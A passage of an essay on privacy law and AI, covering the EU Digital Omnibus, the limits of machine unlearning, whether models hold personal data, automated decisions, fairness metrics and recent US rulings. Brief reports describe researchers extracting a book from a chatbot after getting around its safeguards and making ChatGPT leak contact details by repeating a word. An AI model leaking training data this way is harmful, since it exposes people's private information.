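The European Commission tried to settle the question by statute in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Article 88c would have expressly allowed developers to rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object. Agence Europe (2026) reports that the EU's two data protection bodies supported the article if it came with safeguards, but that by April member states opposed it. The May draft deleted the article and moved much of its wording into a recital, an explanatory passage without the force of an article. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel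 to the Referee*, complained that both the clear legal basis and the unconditional right to object had been lost.

On October 21, 2026, the member states reversed themselves and agreed on a new version, now called Article 88bis. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would write into law a practice that many developers already follow. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027. Until the Council and Parliament agree, the existing GDPR applies.

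Max Schrems calls the text "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI*, a statement from the privacy group he founded. The group reads the article as making AI training automatically lawful. That reading may go too far, since the article refers to the existing legal basis, which includes a balancing test. The group's complaint about safeguards is stronger, because the new article mentions only the ordinary right to object, which people already have and a company can sometimes override. The text would restore the part of the Commission's bargain that benefits developers, but not the public's unconditional right to object.

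### Why deleting a record doesn't change the model

Even an unconditional right to object has a deadline. As ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* puts it, the right becomes "largely theoretical" once the data is in a trained model. The reason lies in how training works:

1. The software gives the model a piece of text and has it predict the next word.
2. It measures the error and calculates how a small change in each weight would reduce it. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output.
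3. It adjusts every weight slightly. In symbols, the new weights are w − η∇L(w, x), where w stands for the old weights, x for the text, L for the error and η for the size of the step. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the other way.
4. It repeats this with the next text, starting from the new weights.

After training, a model can run without the original text, so if a developer deletes a web page containing your phone number from its files, the model's weights don't change. Engineers can't just subtract the adjustment your page made to the weights either, because every later adjustment was calculated from weights the page had already changed. The sure way to remove the page's influence is to train again without it, which is extremely expensive for a large model.

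Deleting training data leaves a trace in the model that Tiffany Li, a law professor, calls an "algorithmic shadow." Solove is mostly concerned about the incentives this creates. A company can collect data illegally, train on it, delete the data when a regulator objects, and keep the benefit.

The problem is smaller for a product like Clearview's. Face recognition typically combines a trained network, which turns each face into a list of numbers, with a database that stores those lists. If the company deletes your entries from the database, searches stop finding you, even if a trace of your photos remains in the network.

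### Destroying the model

The Federal Trade Commission addressed the trace that personal data leaves in trained models in its 2021 case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. Everalbum had turned on face recognition by default for most users while suggesting that it was optional, and had used some of their photos to develop its own face recognition technology. It had also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The commission ordered Everalbum to delete those photos, the face data it had taken without consent, and "any models or algorithms" it had developed with improperly obtained data.

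Solove thinks this remedy fits where a company gathered most of its data improperly, or where the algorithm causes considerable harm. Destroying a whole system over one person's record would be "overkill." He also cites Li's worry that the remedy could ruin startups, and he can't imagine any regulator ordering a company like OpenAI to delete a very popular model.

These limits are sensible for a company like Everalbum, but they conflict with *The Great Scrape*. If scraping without a public interest justification is improper, then developers improperly gathered much of the data behind today's language models, and Solove's own test would call for destroying those models. Solove and Hartzog acknowledge that if regulators applied the remedy to models built by massive scraping, "perhaps most would have to be deleted." Solove needs a remedy that goes further than deleting a file but stops short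 of destroying a model.

### Can a model unlearn?

The obvious way to try to remove personal data from a trained model is machine unlearning, in which engineers adjust the model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data, without retraining it from scratch. A common method is to reverse the training step, changing the weights to make the unwanted text less likely, while training the model further on other text to preserve its general abilities.

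So far, unlearning methods often hide information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models after unlearning, then again after compressing them by rounding their weights to four bits, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware. With methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models still had 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after. The researchers argue that these methods change the weights so little that rounding often restores the old values.

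Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the remaining facts, although the retraining text did not contain those facts.

Developers can also filter a model's output. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had falsely linked to a sexual harassment scandal. Such a filter helps the person named, but it also blocks harmless questions about anyone with the same name and leaves the model itself unchanged.

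### Does the model itself contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model contains no personal data, because it holds only fragments of words and the statistical relations between them. The authority concluded that people can exercise their rights, such as erasure, over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model.

The European Data Protection Board disagreed five months later. In Opinion 28/2024, it said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from the model, or of getting that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case. They may order a developer to erase an unlawfully built model, though they must consider milder measures.

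The Board's argument is stronger, because models sometimes reproduce their training data word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly verbatim, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. The risk to most individuals is much lower, because a private person's phone number may appear on the web only once, while Harry Potter appears in many copies. But in 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to print real people's contact details by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

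Courts in copyright cases have disagreed about whether AI models contain copies of their training data. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that an image model that stores no pictures is not itself an infringing copy. A week later, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorized by OpenAI's models were copies inside the models. For privacy law, California's legislature has settled the question by providing in the CCPA, effective January 2025, that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information."

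California's approach makes the right to delete harder to satisfy because it extends the right to AI models, which engineers can't yet reliably edit. Deletion is harder still when a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, since even perfect unlearning would fix only the developer's own copy.

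## What rules does Solove want instead, and would they work?

Solove would move most of the work of protecting privacy from individuals to organizations. A company would have to avoid causing harm and undue risk even if its customers had consented, and it would be held responsible for any damage if it failed.

One model is the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and sets stricter requirements for riskier systems. The GDPR already does a little of this by making organizations assess high-risk projects beforehand. Solove calls the focus on harm and risk "a step in the right direction" and wants privacy law in general to adopt it, not only AI rules.

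Solove also wants the law to make creators of AI tools restrict harmful uses such as deepfakes. The EU has adopted a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Solove argues that people should know whether they are talking to a human or to AI. The AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI from August 2, 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*.

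### Who assesses the risk?

Solove raises several problems with regulating risk and resolves few of them. Most laws let organizations assess their own systems, which he compares to asking a fox to assess the danger to the chickens. A government agency would be more independent, but it would know less about each system and need enough staff to examine thousands.

If companies write the assessments, someone has to decide who else reads them. Disclosure would expose a company that did a cursory job or ignored its own findings. But employees who expect outside readers may write public relations instead of a candid assessment. California's compromise is reasonable. Companies must send the state's privacy agency a summary of their assessments, starting in 2028, and hand over a full report if the agency asks.

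Deciding when to review AI systems is also hard. Review before release is close to licensing and slows everyone down, but review afterward may come too late. Solove says only that lawmakers must balance the two. They could reserve advance review for systems that could do irreversible harm, such as by leaking a face database, and review other systems once they are in use.

The risks of general-purpose models are even harder to assess. To assess a hiring tool, you ask who will use it, on whom and for what, but a chatbot has millions of users with different purposes. Solove quotes Josephine Wolff, William Lehr and Christopher Yoo, who think it "nearly impossible" to assess such a model's risks meaningfully.

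That seems too pessimistic if the law divides the work of assessing risks between developers and the organizations that use their models. A developer can measure how often its model reveals phone numbers from the training data, and an employer that uses the model to rank applicants can assess the ranking. The AI Act divides the work in roughly this way. However, privacy isn't among the four risks that the EU's code of practice for the most powerful models singles out (weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation).

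Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, raises a deeper objection, warning that risk regulation is often "not well suited to unquantifiable and contested individualized harms." Many privacy harms fit that description. Nobody can put a price on a woman's fear that her employer has guessed she is ill, so an assessor who adds up costs may leave it out.

Solove answers that the law must also give harmed individuals some redress. This would be difficult in American courts. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue for damages over the flag. For the rest, the Court ruled, the risk that someone might see the flag was not a concrete harm. A privacy law based on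 risk would therefore depend heavily on regulators to enforce it.

### Why nobody can correct a prediction

Automated decisions are a good test of Solove's approach because the usual right to correct data does little for people who face them. If your credit file wrongly lists a missed payment, you can show that you paid. But if a model gives you a 70% chance of defaulting next year, you can't prove it wrong, because nothing has happened yet. Even repaying the loan wouldn't refute the prediction, since about 30% of such borrowers would repay if it were accurate.

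Acting on a prediction can also keep people from learning that it was wrong. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. If police watch a group more closely because software predicts that its members will commit more crime, they will probably make more arrests, and the prediction will look accurate.

Solove says predictions about individuals are nearly impossible to challenge, but a regulator can test them in bulk. If a lender gives 1,000 borrowers a 70% chance of default, about 700 of them should default if the predictions are accurate. Only someone with all the borrowers' results can run that test, which is a good argument for making companies responsible for testing.

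Solove's main case is *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had linked to a drive-by shooting, pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to prison. Loomis objected that the prediction rested on data about other people. He also couldn't examine how the program worked, because its maker claimed the method was a trade secret.

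The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, partly because the judge had been free to ignore the score. It required warnings about the program's limits and said judges must not treat the score as decisive. Solove agrees with the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman that such steps create only an "appearance of legality."

Solove writes that the rating led to a longer sentence, but the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without it. No one else can check that, and perhaps the judge can't either, so it is hard to know how much difference the freedom to ignore a score makes.

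Solove concludes from cases like this that people "should be evaluated based on their own actions, not on what others do." This is persuasive for prison sentences, although an experienced judge's hunch about a defendant also comes from seeing other defendants. As a general rule, it would abolish most insurance, since an insurer charges a careful 18-year-old more because of how other 18-year-olds drive.

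### Adding a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where an exception allows such decisions, people can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. The word "solely" excludes most of the decisions that worry Solove, including one like Loomis's, because a person usually approves them. Solove would apply the law wherever automation plays "a material role." That would cover a judge who relies on a risk score, but not an official who only glances at a statistic.

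Solove also doubts that human review does much good. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed the evidence and found that people rely too much on automated advice and give extra weight to the factors the algorithm emphasizes. Incentives probably make this worse, since an employee who wrongly overrides a score has to explain why, while one who follows a wrong score can blame the software.

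European courts have made Article 22 broader than Solove's account suggests. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court ruled that the article applied to Uber's deactivation of drivers it suspected of fraud, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) went further that December in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit bureau in the case. SCHUFA had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had turned the applicant down. The bureau could argue that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision.

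The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* explains that the court feared a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. The result is close to Solove's material-role test, but the court kept the word "solely," so a bank that calculates its own scores and has employees genuinely weigh them against other evidence still falls outside Article 22.

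The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a customer who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The company owed her an explanation but not the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The CJEU said the explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, according to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what she may see, an independent check that Loomis didn't get.

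Solove objects that nobody can understand a decision without everyone else's data. That objection is weaker here, because the CJEU suggested a simpler kind of explanation, telling the customer how different data would have changed the result. She could learn, for example, that one fewer unpaid bill would have got her the phone. But she still wouldn't know whether the rule was fair, which is what Solove wants the law to examine.

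### What is a fair decision?

Some scholars think algorithms would make decisions fairer. Cass Sunstein argues that they can prevent unequal treatment and avoid the mental shortcuts that mislead people. Orly Lobel argues that they can detect discrimination early. There is good evidence for this view. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues calculated in 2018 that using an algorithm to decide bail in New York City could have reduced the number of defendants jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime, and could also have reduced racial disparities.

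Solove replies that an algorithm learns from a biased society and spreads the bias everywhere. Amazon built a hiring tool from ten years of its own hiring data and found that it favored men. Deleting race or sex from the data doesn't solve this, because other facts reveal them. A tool may also create new kinds of discrimination, for example against people with a certain eye color. A few human decision makers can at least break with a common prejudice and start to change it.

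This danger is real if every employer buys the same tool. But the Amazon story also supports Sunstein and Lobel, since the company found the bias in its software and dropped it. Testers can run a program a thousand times with only the applicant's sex changed, which they can't do with a hiring manager.

Solove wants regulators to examine the substance of decisions, not just the procedure. He says little about who would define fairness, a serious gap because reasonable definitions conflict. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica studied scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white ones. The program's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both races.

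Both could be right, as an invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Rated high risk but don't reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that prove right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 40% | 10% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool catches 60% of reoffenders in each. Yet someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in group A. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this follows from arithmetic:

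false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be right, and t is the share of reoffenders the tool rates high-risk. If v and t are the same for two groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must differ unless the tool makes no false alarms. Even p is disputable, because it usually counts arrests, which partly depend on where the police patrol.

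Someone has to choose between these definitions. Solove cites a proposal by the law professor Ari Waldman that regulators and academic experts should audit algorithms for "adherence to social values," but this leaves open whose values they would use. He also cites Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who would use the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair business practices. That is more promising because Congress has already defined the test. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. In 2023, the commission used this power to bar the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after its system led employees to accuse innocent customers of shoplifting.

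### What lawmakers have done since

California's rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from January 2027, depart from Solove's advice on the main point. An early draft covered software that substantially helped a person decide, but the final version covers only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision making. The rules are better on the quality of review, because a human reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Californians can also opt out, with exceptions, but Solove thinks the law relies too much on individual tasks of this kind.

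Colorado's AI law has moved closer to Solove's proposals in scope, but further from them in substance. In 2024 the state passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI, but repealed it on May 14, 2026, before it took effect. The replacement applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and this test is very nearly Solove's.

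But the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that the law no longer requires annual impact assessments and that only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law keeps notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, but Solove considers these procedural measures insufficient. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

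The AI Act comes closest to what Solove wants. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life and check their training data for bias, although most will certify their own compliance. However, National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed these duties in July for AI used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. They now start on December 2, 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to ensure that companies have the technical standards they need before the duties begin. That is a fair reason, but the delay leaves Europeans relying on Article 22 for another year.

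### Data the police already have

Solove argues that the Fourth Amendment limits how the government collects data but hardly restricts what it does with the data afterward. In 2006, for instance, a federal appeals court held that an officer who ran a license plate through a police database had not conducted a search. The limits on collection are weak too. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they have shared with a business, such as a bank, and the police can often buy data.

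The Supreme Court strengthened the limits on collection in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a warrant ordering Google to say which phones had been within 150 meters. Google first gave them anonymous location data for 19 users, then more location data for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that this wasn't a search, because police obtained only two hours of data and Chatrie had voluntarily shared it with Google.

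On June 29, 2026, the Court rejected both arguments and held that obtaining the data was a search. Writing for the majority, Justice Elena Kagan described location history as a personal journal that users reasonably regard as their own, even though Google stores it. Solove was pleased and wrote on his blog that the Court is narrowing the third-party doctrine until it rarely applies.

*Chatrie* does not close the gap Solove describes, because it applies when police obtain data. It sets no limit on running AI over camera footage or files the government already holds. Part of the reasoning might eventually help, because Kagan worried less about the two hours than about the huge database from which police could select them. A later court could have the same concern about the government's own databases.

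Solove thinks courts must find the point at which ordinary analysis becomes too powerful to leave unregulated, but another part of the Court's opinion makes that harder. The Court said it had never treated the Fourth Amendment as applying only once an intrusion "goes too far," and it rejected the government's proposal partly because nobody could say how many hours were too many. If judges dislike drawing such lines for data collection, they are unlikely to draw them for analysis.

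The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and Reason's *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* notes that the appeals court has since turned to that question. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have held the warrant invalid because the officers chose whom to investigate further. They first wanted more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

Even valid warrants may not protect people much. Solove cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications and took a median of three minutes to review each one. He wants rules for how officials use AI, independent oversight of that use, and penalties for misuse. Legislatures would have to create most of these safeguards. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, also argues that without legislation, digital privacy protection could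 peak with the *Chatrie* decision.

### Audits and fines

Solove wants companies to be overseen through both internal checks and independent audits. Companies could disclose details about their training data without publishing the data itself, and let outside experts examine their algorithms. He would also require developers to consider the views of groups that represent the people affected. Poor and minority defendants, for example, rarely have any say over the software that helps decide who stays in jail before trial. But developers could easily satisfy a duty to consider these views without changing anything, and Solove doesn't say what should happen if they ignore them.

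New York City has tried independent audits. Since July 2023, employers that use certain hiring software must have an outside auditor test it for race and sex bias and must publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 had posted an audit. The rest may not have broken the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Solove's "material role" test would have the same weakness unless a regulator could check a company's own assessment.

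Solove doubts that fines will deter AI companies, because "extraordinary riches" await the winners. A company can break the law, make a fortune, and later pay back a small part of it. In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims that it had tracked people's locations and private browsing and collected their faceprints and voiceprints without consent. That was about 0.4% of the $350 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2024.

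A fine can deter a company even if it is small next to the company's revenue, as long as the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the profit from breaking the law. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue. If the chance of getting caught is one in four, even the maximum fine has an expected cost of only 1% of revenue, and a company could easily earn more than that from an illegally trained model. Regulators could instead tie the fine to the company's gain, but nobody knows how to calculate how much of a large model's profit came from the illegal data.
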